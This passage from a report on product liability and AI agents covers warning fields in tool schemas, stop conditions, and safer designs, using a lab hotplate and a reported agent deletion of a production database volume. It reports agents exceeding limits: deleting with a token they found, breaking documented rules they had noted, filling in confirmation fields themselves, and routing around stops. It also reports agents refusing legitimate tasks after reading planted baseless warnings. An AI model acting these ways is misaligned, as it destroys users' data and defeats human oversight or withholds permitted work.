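Many providers also publish a machine-readable API description file, usually in the OpenAPI format, that lists every command with its inputs and possible replies. Like an MCP schema, such a file can set a maximum for a number, but the more serious information tends to appear in free text. In Sail Research's OpenAPI file, only the free-text description of the deletion command includes the facts that deletion makes a volume's contents permanently unreachable and that the user must first shut down every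 virtual machine still using the volume.

Such fields need not be difficult to add. In November 2026 the MCP project published a draft extension for file uploads that includes a `maxSize` field, with an example value of 150 megabytes. A host can check a file against the limit before sending it. The field mainly protects the server from oversized files, but a similar one could hold a safety limit.

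### What no standard field expresses

Most of these signals concern one call at a time. The hotplate could receive three consecutive calls, each for 30 minutes at 280 °C and within the schema's limits, and stay hot for an hour and a half. Similarly, a payment tool that limits each payment to $500 doesn't limit the total. Rate limits count requests rather than minutes of heating or dollars. A host could keep a running total, but if two agents share the plate through different hosts, only the server receives both agents' calls.

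Scopes also omit the purpose of access. They limit only which actions a caller may take and on what. Nothing in PocketOS's token, for example, limited its use to managing web domains.

No separate field marks an action as irreversible, since `destructiveHint` covers both moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. There is also no standard way to state how long an undo window lasts. After Railway extended its undo window to deletions made through the API, a customer deleted a volume and the API returned `volumeDelete: true`, but the volume stayed on the list for the next 48 hours (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The customer assumed the command had failed and kept sending it. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

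Providers also have to use free text to describe required surroundings, such as a running fume hood. They don't need to declare a condition if their server can check it. Akamai's API, for instance, refuses to delete a volume during a migration. The hotplate's server, however, normally has no information about the hood.

### A specimen declaration for the hotplate

MCP allows providers to attach fields of their own to a tool, in a section called `_meta`. The hotplate's maker could use it to publish a declaration like this one:

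| Field | Value | Nearest standard signal |
|---|---|---|
| `hazard` | Heated solvents give off flammable vapour. | None |
| `consequence` | The vapour can catch fire and burn people nearby. | None |
| `max_temperature` | 300 °C | A maximum in the input schema |
| `max_total_duration` | 30 minutes, adding up all calls from all callers until the plate has cooled | A maximum for each call |
| `required_surroundings` | A fume hood, running the whole time | None |
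| `permitted_purpose` | Heating laboratory samples | None |
| `reversibility` | Callers can switch the plate off, but cannot undo a fire or restore a spoiled sample. | `destructiveHint`, in part |
| `how_to_avoid` | Confirm that the hood is running before every heating call. | None |
| `source` | Operating manual, version 3 | None |

A full declaration would also need fields for stopping, but even this short one covers much more than the four annotations. It would supply the "reasonable alternative warning" that Henderson and Twerski want the law to require claimants to offer.

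The main drawback of private fields is that ordinary hosts do not read them, so the maker should repeat the essential points in the tool's description: "Heated solvents give off flammable vapour that can cause a fire. Run only under a working fume hood, at no more than 300 °C and for no more than 30 minutes in total."

### The legal test of adequacy

American courts have no single formula for an adequate warning, but they generally consider whether it is specific about the hazard, its consequence and how to avoid it, prominent enough for users to notice, and consistent with the company's other statements. In *Martin v. Hacker* (1993), a case about blood-pressure drugs, New York's highest court asked whether the warning was accurate, clear, consistent and forceful enough for the risk.

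The specimen does well on specificity because it has separate fields for the hazard, the consequence and how to avoid it. A bare `destructiveHint: true` would do badly because it warns of some danger without identifying it. Railway's *Backups* page only states the caveat about wiping a volume, while its guide to Postgres backups also explains what the danger means for customers: "Backups protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself." The guide then recommends another kind of copy to protect against that deletion.

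The prominence of a warning is harder to judge when the reader is a model. Courts can consider the size, colour and position of the text on a physical label. For an agent, it matters more whether the warning arrives with the tool or the call, or is on a page that the agent would have to look up. A warning in a private field that the host ignores is therefore poorly placed. The tool's description is a better place for it, and a request for confirmation during the call is better still because it can also reach a person.

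It is unsettled whether a court would require an adequate warning to the model or to the human user. The hotplate's maker should plan for both and put the same warning in the manual and on the screen where a customer first connects an agent.

The maker must also avoid contradicting the declaration. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court accepted that a drug company's aggressive promotion could cancel out its warnings to doctors. The hotplate's maker would likewise undermine its own warning if it declared a 30-minute limit while advertising unattended overnight heating, or if it set `destructiveHint` to false to spare users the prompts.

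Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's two documents on deleting volumes would probably have failed this test. The developer guide was specific about the consequence, permanent deletion, but did not explain how to avoid the danger, for example by deleting through the dashboard or keeping a copy elsewhere. The warning was fairly prominent for a programmer reading about that command, but not for an agent that never opened the guide. The worst failing was that the documents were inconsistent, because Railway's volumes documentation described a 48-hour recovery window that did not apply to the API. Someone who read both could reasonably have concluded that "permanently" meant "after 48 hours". Railway's publicity made that reading more likely. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* had told customers that they could undo volume deletions, without mentioning an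 exception for the API. In August 2026, three months after Railway had extended the window to the API, the developer guide still had the old sentence about permanent deletion, so the documents remained inconsistent, although the guide was now the one in error.

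## Stop conditions and the power to halt

The hotplate's declaration requires an agent to confirm that the fume hood is running before every heating call, but does not specify what should happen if the hood fails during a run. Someone or something then has to turn off the heat, so a stop condition must specify the action to take as well as the danger.

Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* that lawmakers have mostly neglected the act of stopping AI systems. Perez thinks terms such as "kill switch" make stopping sound purely technical. Stopping a system also depends on rules about who may do it and on what evidence.

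### What a stop condition has to specify

A complete stop condition answers six questions:

1. What triggers the halt? A program can check whether the hood's sensor reports a fault, but not whether "conditions become unsafe".
2. Who may halt? Anyone in the laboratory should be able to switch off the plate, but an agent should not obey every message that tells it to stop. In a case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.
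3. What stops? It could be one call, the agent, the plate or everything connected to the plate.
4. What state is safe? Switching off may not be enough, because a plate at 280 °C stays hot for some time.
5. What must survive the halt? Investigators will need a record of the calls, and the chemist may want the sample.
6. When may work resume, and who decides? If the agent can simply send the heating command again, the halt is only a pause.

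### When stopping causes harm

Cutting the power to a chemical plant at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order that ends in a defined safe state. American federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators".

Perez also describes the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. An engineer had parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. Hand brakes and air brakes together held the train, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut its fuel and electrical power, as railway instructions directed. This made the locomotive safe, but the air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

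Halting an agent partway through a task can cause problems. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If someone halts it halfway, neither database will be complete, and any program that uses just one of them will be missing customers.

With the hotplate, the simplest mistake is to halt the agent and not the plate. If the agent host shuts the agent down between the command to heat and the command to switch off, the plate stays on. Halting only the plate can also be dangerous. An agent that controls a pump as well might keep adding reagent to a flask that has gone cold, and the accumulated reagent could react all at once when someone reheats the flask. The plate's maker may not know that the laboratory has a pump.

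### From the escalator to agentic AI

Perez analyses stops along four dimensions. Technical affordances are the ways to interrupt a system, including how fast they work and what damage they may do. Interruption authority is the right to use them. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a halt. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts, for example whether a bystander's alarm is enough or an expert must confirm it.

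Perez then compares four paradigms, each based on a different technology:

| Paradigm | What people can stop | Who may stop it | What justifies a stop | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stop (escalator) | The whole machine, immediately and usually safely | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Anyone's |
| Sequenced shutdown (process plant) | The process, in stages | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds set in advance | That of certified experts and officials |
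| Networked stop (railway) | One train, in coordination with the others | Passengers can raise the alarm, while drivers and controllers can also check it | Rules that differ by role | That of passengers and staff |
| Agentic AI | Parts of the system, at several sites | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the regulated company's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

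Even a simple stop button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they suggest that a stop button needs publicity as well as a label.

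The person who notices a danger may lack the authority to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge order one. An AI agent could similarly have a duty to tell a person about a possible danger, even when it has no authority to shut equipment down.

On Victorian railways, staff clipped small explosive charges to the track behind a stalled train, and a driver who ran over one had to stop. An 1898 rule book required the driver to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A networked device can follow the same rule by switching itself off when it loses contact with a sensor.

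Agentic AI combines the difficulties of the other three, and the system may work around an attempt to stop it. Perez lists six sites where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Stopping the model does not cancel commands it has already issued. If the agent loses access to one tool, it may try another. Halting an agent at any of these sites does not reverse a payment or restore a deleted record.

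Perez lists the deployer as the party that typically controls the interfaces to tools, which seems only partly right. A deployer can disconnect a tool from its agent, but PocketOS's agent called Railway's API directly with a token it had found. Cursor might have blocked that request before it was sent, but after that only Railway could have refused it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

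To find out how often stops happen, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop classification rules and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements by fixed rules and, in harder cases, by personal judgement. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

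In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Among the 241 stops, automatic technical cut-offs were the rarest kind:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| A government agency or other executive authority | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off in the system | 32 |

A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The PocketOS deletion would not have had a stop, since the volume was gone in nine seconds. The 80 percent figure partly reflects how quickly harm can happen. It also reflects what people report, because a halt that quietly prevents harm is less likely to enter the database.

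Perez found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 cases. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop was available, which Perez attributed to missing legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and missing technology in 126.

That result depends heavily on one coding rule. The models had to classify harm from deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Excluding those 331 cases would make the split 175 to 126, and reclassifying them as technical would reverse the finding.

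Perez counted 120 incidents as agentic, meaning that the system pursued an objective over several steps with limited supervision. Something stopped the system in 32 percent of them, compared with 18 percent of non-agentic incidents. In 35 agentic incidents, a stop was possible but absent. The missing element was technical in 30 of these and legal in five.

This result is more relevant to tool providers, but it rests on few cases. The 30 technical gaps involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. Perez treats the breakdown as exploratory, and the coding of autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the study. If the pattern holds, giving an official the power to halt an agent would often achieve little, because somebody would first have to build a way to halt it.

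The coding has other weaknesses. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. Perez registered the hypotheses and the rules for settling disagreements after both models had finished coding and after reviewing a preview of 200 incidents, though before applying those rules to the whole set.

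### What AI laws require

Perez also examined forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Seven of them contain a binding requirement on stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The proportion depends partly on how one counts them, because thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots.

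Only the EU AI Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others cover stopping a service or its use. Under the Korean act, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve and when to resume.

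Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a "high-risk" AI system, a category the act defines by use, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The act does not define a safe state. The company that supplies the AI system must build in the means to stop it, and the deployer must assign someone to oversee it. No public authority controls the stop button. Under Article 26, the deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk.

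Article 14 would probably not have helped in either of this report's examples, since neither a coding agent nor an agent that sets temperatures is obviously high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, states in its recitals that AI intended solely for automation or convenience does not fulfil a safety function. The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses, such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 does not bind tool providers directly, although Article 25 requires suppliers of tools built into a high-risk system to agree in writing to help the system's provider comply.

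### What the rules for machines add

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation's Annex III sets separate rules for normal stops and operational stops, and it also requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Resetting the emergency stop must not restart the machine.

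One technical standard that Perez cites requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions. Another distinguishes cutting the power immediately from bringing a machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power.

Manufacturers must also provide instructions, which the European Union defines as information on the intended and proper use of a machine, the precautions to take and how to keep it safe throughout its lifetime. The regulation therefore combines a physical control with written information, and a complete stop condition for the hotplate would include both.

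The regulation may not cover the hotplate, however, because a machine must have a drive system and at least one moving part, and a plain hotplate has neither. Many laboratory hotplates also have a motor that turns a magnet to stir the liquid, so these could qualify. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but that probably does not describe a commercial model meant for everyday use. The regulation clearly does not cover Railway's API.

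Software can still be a "safety component" if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function in a machine. A program that turns off a stirring hotplate when the hood fails might qualify. EUROGIP explains that the July amendment moved the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

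### Stops that only a tool provider can supply

A tool provider can stop an agent without the cooperation of the model or the host, because the provider's server can reject a credential, refuse a call or delay a command.

A deployer can delete its own copy of a token, but other copies keep working until the provider's server rejects them, so providers need to offer a quick way to revoke tokens. Revocation would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which was over before anyone could react. Revocation can also make matters worse. If the hotplate's server revokes the agent's token during a heating run, the agent can no longer switch the hotplate off. The server should turn off the heat itself whenever it revokes a token, or keep accepting the "off" command.

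Refusing calls past a threshold works faster because no human has to decide. The hotplate's server can enforce the 30-minute total this way. A threshold can also be a condition rather than a number. For example, a database host can usually tell whether a volume belongs to a running service and could refuse to delete it until someone has shut the service down.

The provider can also hold a command before it takes final effect. Perez proposes that the law require a hold for specified actions, such as delaying a bank transfer or keeping a deletion recoverable, with exceptions where delay is dangerous. Railway's 48-hour undo window is one such hold, giving people time to notice a mistake an agent made in seconds. A hold is less useful for the hotplate, because delaying the "off" command would be dangerous and delaying the "heat" command would not help if the hood failed later.

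The maker of a physical device can also fit a manual control. Perez would require equipment that agents operate to have a clearly marked one that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. On the hotplate, this would be a switch on the front that overrides the API, so a colleague who smells solvent could stop the heating without an account.

A provider that can block an agent does not automatically have a legal right to do so. When LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from copying users' public profiles, hiQ won a court order against the block, and an appeal court upheld the order twice. LinkedIn prevailed after more than five years, through its contract terms and a settlement. A provider that issues its own credentials will often be in a stronger position, but it should still tell customers in advance when it may cut an agent off.

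### Stops that depend on what the deployer knows

Many triggers depend on facts that only the deployer knows, such as whether anyone is in the room and whether a particular reaction becomes dangerous if it cools suddenly. The deployer is therefore partly responsible for writing the stop conditions that use those triggers.

The provider can still give the deployer a way to enter the information. Railway could let customers such as PocketOS mark a volume as production data. It would then refuse to delete that volume without a person's approval, even if the agent misidentified the environment as staging.

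The hotplate could have a socket for the hood's airflow sensor and heat only while it receives a signal that the hood is running. Process plants often use the same principle, so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. The laboratory would have to install and test the sensor, but the agent would not have to notice that the hood had failed.

### The hotplate's stop conditions

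The maker could add these fields to the hotplate's declaration:

| Field | Value | Who makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| `stop_triggers_internal` | The plate exceeds 300 °C or reaches its total time limit. | The maker |
| `stop_triggers_external` | The hood reports a fault, or the plate receives no hood signal for ten seconds. | The laboratory installs the sensor, and the maker programs the response |
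| `who_may_halt` | Anyone at the bench, using the front switch, and any authorised caller, using the API. The agent needs no approval to switch off. | The maker |
| `what_halts` | Heating and all waiting heating commands, from every caller. Other equipment keeps running. | The maker for the plate, the laboratory for pumps and other equipment |
| `safe_state` | The heater is off, the surface is below 50 °C and the vapour has cleared. | The maker turns off the heat, and the laboratory checks the air |
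| `preserved` | A log of calls, temperatures and hood signals that the agent cannot change. The sample may spoil. | The maker |
| `resume` | A person at the bench has checked the hood and the flask and reset the plate. No API call can do this. | The laboratory |

If the hood now fails in the twelfth minute, the plate turns off its heater ten seconds after the signal stops. The server sends the host an error message: the hood has failed, the agent must not try to heat the flask by other means, and a person must reset the plate. The plate stays off even if the agent ignores the error. The agent can then stop the pump, if it controls one, and call the chemist.

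If the laboratory has not connected a sensor, the plate cannot detect the failure. The maker could block all remote heating until someone connects one, or it could allow remote heating and state that a person must stay in the room to watch the hood. With the second option, safety depends on someone reading and following that instruction.

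## Whether a warning would have prevented the harm, and when a safer design is required

Suppose the hotplate's maker never tells customers that someone must watch the fume hood. The hood fails during an unattended run, and the vapour catches fire and burns a chemist. Even if the maker should have given that instruction, the chemist's claim fails unless the instruction would have prevented the burns.

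### The heeding presumption

Nobody can observe how a person would have responded to a warning that was never given. Some American courts therefore apply the heeding presumption. Once the claimant shows that there was no adequate warning, the court presumes that the claimant would have followed one, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. It might show that the claimant never opened the manual or had ignored a similar warning on another machine. A survey on JD Supra, a legal news site, lists 16 American jurisdictions that expressly recognise the presumption, some of them only in limited circumstances.

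The presumption comes from comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement. The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that, under the comment, a seller that gives a warning may "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". Courts that adopted the presumption let claimants rely on the same assumption. The defence lawyer Bexis (2015) calls this a false equivalence, because a seller with an adequate warning wins before anyone asks about causation and so never needs the assumption. According to Bexis (2014), the drafters of the Third Restatement also criticised comment j, calling its language "unfortunate".

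Missouri's highest court adopted the presumption that a claimant would have read and followed a warning because claimants would otherwise face a "Catch-22" (Hoffman, 2017). They would have to prove what they would have done with a warning, but a court would have to exclude their evidence on that point as speculation. Nevada's highest court rejected the presumption because warnings "often go unread or, where read, ignored" (quoted by the law firm Butler Snow). Alabama requires substantial evidence that the claimant would have read and followed the warning. Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case* notes that California does not recognise the presumption either, citing a 2010 case that two plumbers brought against a gas company.

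If the reader is an AI model, even a court that applies the presumption may have better evidence than usual, because a log can show that the agent never opened the page containing the warning. A manufacturer can rarely prove that a person never glanced at a label. A warning to an agent prevents harm only if the text reaches the model and either the model or the host then acts on it. Researchers measured each of these steps in 2026.

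### Whether the text reaches the model

Coding agents seldom consult API documentation, at least in the files they work with. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) extracted 94,813 events from 557 real coding sessions. Only 3,033 involved documentation, and API references made up 1.3 percent of those. The agents mostly used their own working notes and instruction files written for agents. The study covers only files in the project's repository, so it would have missed an agent that looked up Railway's guide on the web. Failures prompted only 7.5 percent of the documentation events, and PocketOS's agent had just run into a failure when it deleted the volume.

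A tool's description is more likely to reach the model than its annotations are, because the host normally supplies the description. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models to use tools safely and found that the annotations often never reached the model. Adding the annotations to the descriptions only slightly increased how often the models asked for confirmation when using unfamiliar tools.

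### Whether the model follows it

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a warning in a tool description, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight models through 544 simulated tasks. In each task the agent had six tools, any of which could do the job. Three were ordinary, and three had far more power than the task needed, such as the power to write directly to a company's staff database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

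The researchers then added a label to each description that stated whether the tool could read, write or administer and rated its power from 1 to 10. In another version, they told the agent to use the least powerful tool that could do the task, and in a third they did both. The table shows the results for four of the models. Each cell gives the rate without a label, with the label, and with both the label and the instruction.

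| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one (%) | Finished without using a powerful tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 → 19.1 → 2.9 | 18.8 → 21.5 → 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 → 5.7 → 0.9 | 3.9 → 5.7 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 → 5.5 → 1.7 | 5.5 → 14.2 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 2.4 → 0.0 | 50.9 → 52.4 → 65.8 |

The label alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Agents tried the ordinary tools once each, got three errors and then often chose a powerful one anyway. Labels worked much better alongside an instruction, which a tool provider does not control. The form of the label also mattered in a smaller test on two Qwen models. Rating each tool's power as low, medium or high cut early use of powerful tools by 16 and 23 percentage points, while a short note in plain words cut it by 6 points on one model and raised it by 5 on the other. With only 100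 tasks, the results for the plain note could be due to chance, but they offer little support for relying on a sentence in the hotplate's description.

Agents also break a rule more often when it is in an internal document than when the user states it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights in 97 invented office scenarios. In each one, the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by deleting mailboxes that the company had to keep for a lawsuit. On average, agents broke the rule in 4.7 percent of runs if the user had stated it and in 32.2 percent if it was in an internal document. When the researchers also pressed the agents to keep going until they finished, the rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent.

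Hardly any of these violations happened because the agent had missed the rule. In the runs with pressure to finish, 98.3 percent of the violations of rules in documents came after the agent was shown the rule. In 87 of 98 such runs examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. A provider's warning is more like a rule in a document than an instruction from the user. However, the scenarios are a hard test because obeying the rule always meant leaving the task unfinished. The models also varied widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1 percent of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 percent.

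Other research covers parts of the problem:

- **Real projects.** Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 6,541 code changes by agents against the projects' instruction files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and almost never followed others. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark built from 12 projects' documentation, agents violated 43.1 percent of the policies that applied.
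- **Usage limits.** *CCTU* (2026) reports that models frequently exceed stated limits on how many times they may call a tool.
- **Checks before acting.** In *MANTRA* (2026), agents tended to make a change without first looking up what the manual told them to check. An agent with this habit might heat the plate without confirming that the hood was running.
- **Consequences in a tool's results.** In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), 15 of 27 agents went ahead in at most a quarter of runs when the results listed other records that depended on the one they were about to change.

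*CONTRA* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a tool description warning against a particular command, along with a safer alternative, and ran the unsafe command anyway. This is only one case, but it shows that even a specific, well-placed warning can fail.

Error messages seem to have more influence. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, saved 168 tasks at the point where a tool call failed, then continued each one with different error texts on five OpenAI models, for a total of 15,120 runs. When a rate-limited tool replied "Wait before retrying.", 94 percent of runs ended without another successful attempt. When the message named the call to repeat after a few seconds, agents completed 88 percent of the tasks.

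Xu and Wu were studying how to keep agents working, so they counted the early endings as failures. A hotplate's maker would want the agent to stop early after the hood fails. But the agents in this experiment could use only the tools supplied for the task, while PocketOS's agent could search files and write its own web requests, which gave it other ways to continue after an error.

These experiments suggest that warnings change what agents do but, with at least some models, leave failure rates too high for a tool that can start a fire. None of them measured how often a provider's hazard warning prevents real damage.

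### Whether the host acts on it

A warning can work without relying on the model if the host reads a label and asks a person for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents do with an ordinary MCP call. By default, 32 of them had no approval step. On 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the host asked for approval on either every MCP call or none.

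That finding could defeat a claim over a missing `destructiveHint`. In prescription drug cases, as Winston & Strawn note, a claim fails if the doctor would have prescribed the same treatment even with the warning. By the same reasoning, a label that the host would have ignored could have prevented the harm only if the model itself had received it and acted differently as a result.

### Replaying the accident

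Unlike an accident involving a human user, one involving an agent could be rerun with a better warning. An expert could restore the saved conversation, replace the real tool with a simulation, and run the task many times with and without the warning. Xu and Wu's experiment already works this way, though they did not design it for use in court.

Suppose a simulated fire occurs in 40 of 100 runs without the warning and in 10 of 100 runs with it. The warning then prevents about 30 of every 40 fires, so there is roughly a 75 percent chance that it would have prevented the real one. This chance is (*a* − *b*) / *a*, where *a* and *b* are the shares of harmful runs without and with the warning. The calculation assumes that the warning never causes a fire. Civil claimants usually have to show that causation is more likely than not, which here means that the warning must cut the share of harmful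 runs by more than half.

A model can respond differently each time, so a few runs of such a test prove little. For one model in Xu and Wu's rate-limit test, 72 runs over 24 tasks still left a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 24 percent. The expert also has to rule out the effect of adding any text at all. When Parkinson and colleagues added irrelevant notes about response times to the tool descriptions, DeepSeek-v3.2's early use of powerful tools rose from 18.6 to 30.7 percent. A fair replay would therefore include a third set of runs with a neutral sentence in place of the warning.

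The model may also have changed or become unavailable by the time of the trial, and the host's system prompt may be different. Even the same model can give different results in a different setup. Parkinson and colleagues measured a rate of 12.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on a test for which the benchmark's creators had reported 55.9 percent.

Finally, each side could try different wordings until one produced the result it wanted. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that a small OpenAI model correctly reused a key for a repeated request in 10 of 40 trials when the tool labeled another key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two larger models reused the correct key in every trial. A court could prevent this search for a favorable wording by requiring the claimant to settle the wording before anyone ran the test. According to Jotwell,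 Henderson and Twerski expect their "reasonable alternative warning" to clarify causation in much the same way.

### Why a warning does not replace a reasonable design

A company cannot always satisfy the law by warning of a danger that it could have removed. Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant risk. The comment explains that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to comply. Similar problems arise with agents, which may never open the page containing the warning, may lose track of a rule during a long task, or may put finishing the task first.

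The leading case is *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, tried to fit a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against both this mistake and leaning over the tyre while inflating it. Martinez argued that a stronger bead, the reinforced edge that grips the rim, would have prevented the explosion. Competitors already used one. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict in his favour, holding that a jury should consider a warning when judging a design, but that a clear warning does not by itself make the design safe.

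The older rule, also in comment j, was that a product is not defective if it carries a warning and is safe for anyone who follows it. Its defenders can argue that Martinez's injury was avoidable and that careful customers should not have to pay for features that protect careless ones. With APIs, such features may delay careful customers, because a script that needs to free storage immediately cannot wait 48 hours. Requiring a company to protect people who ignore its instructions also gives customers less reason to read them. And a jury that sees only one accident may underestimate how much a safeguard burdens everyone else.

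Cost is a good reason to limit the rule to reasonable designs, as comment l does. Where no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough. The argument about careless users is weaker when the user is an agent, because the deployer who suffers the loss may never have seen the warning, and the provider can test how often common models ignore it.

### Four designs compared

| Design | At PocketOS | On the hotplate | Main weakness |
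|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | A token confined to staging could not have deleted the production volume. | A token could cap the temperature but could not tell whether the hood was on. | The agent can still misuse whatever the token allows. |
| Confirmation by a person | Someone would have seen the request before the deletion. | Someone could check the hood before heating starts. | People may approve out of habit, and unattended work has to wait. |
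| Undo window | PocketOS could have restored the volume the same day. | It cannot reverse a fire. | It does not reach effects outside the system. |
| Refusal past a limit | The server could have refused to delete a volume in use. | The plate could switch off when the hood signal stops. | The provider has to be able to detect the limit. |

Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do, regardless of what it has read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states the principle as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." But a token that legitimately allows deletion won't stop the agent from deleting the wrong volume.

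Confirmation works only if a person gives it. Some servers have the model add a field such as `confirm=true`, and when Yao and colleagues gave five hosts an ordinary deletion task, the model filled in the field itself. They estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools on MCP servers have no confirmation step of their own.

An undo window lets agents work without interruption, but its value depends on what the provider saved and what has happened since. In controlled experiments with files and databases, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found that recovery depended on both. Some effects also spread beyond the tool. For example, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that restoring a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out. It recommends more review before actions that are harder to repair.

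Refusing calls works well for limits that a server can measure, and most models seem to comply. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) blocked calls that broke a procedure and returned a warning, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. The seven models they tested rarely repeated a blocked call, and five of them followed the procedure better as a result. Ending the run after three violations worked worst for four of the seven, because the agent had no chance to recover. A server should therefore usually refuse the dangerous call but keep accepting safe ones.

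The strongest candidate for a reasonable alternative design is a hotplate with a socket for the hood's sensor. If the socket adds little to the price, then under comment l the maker probably could not rely on an instruction to watch the hood. For a cheap plate meant only for warming water, the instruction might be enough.

### Whether agents suffer from too many warnings

The objection to overwarning in *DeVries* concerned human readers. A model does not skip the hundredth label out of boredom, and the host can supply every label each time. This suggests that providers could warn agents about far more than manufacturers could print on a machine.

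But extra text can still affect a model. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that as their context filled up, models became worse at obeying prohibitions but kept doing what they had been told to do. A long list of "never" statements from ten tools might therefore make a model less likely to obey the one that matters. A model may follow "check the hood before heating" for longer than "never heat without a hood", though nobody has tested hazard warnings in this way.

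Agents can also take warnings too seriously. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested three models by placing baseless warnings in material they read during legitimate tasks. All three sometimes refused to continue, and they refused much more often when given a general instruction to be cautious. For one model, the rate rose from about a tenth of tasks to more than four-fifths. Providers that exaggerate their warnings to protect themselves could make agents less useful without making them safer.

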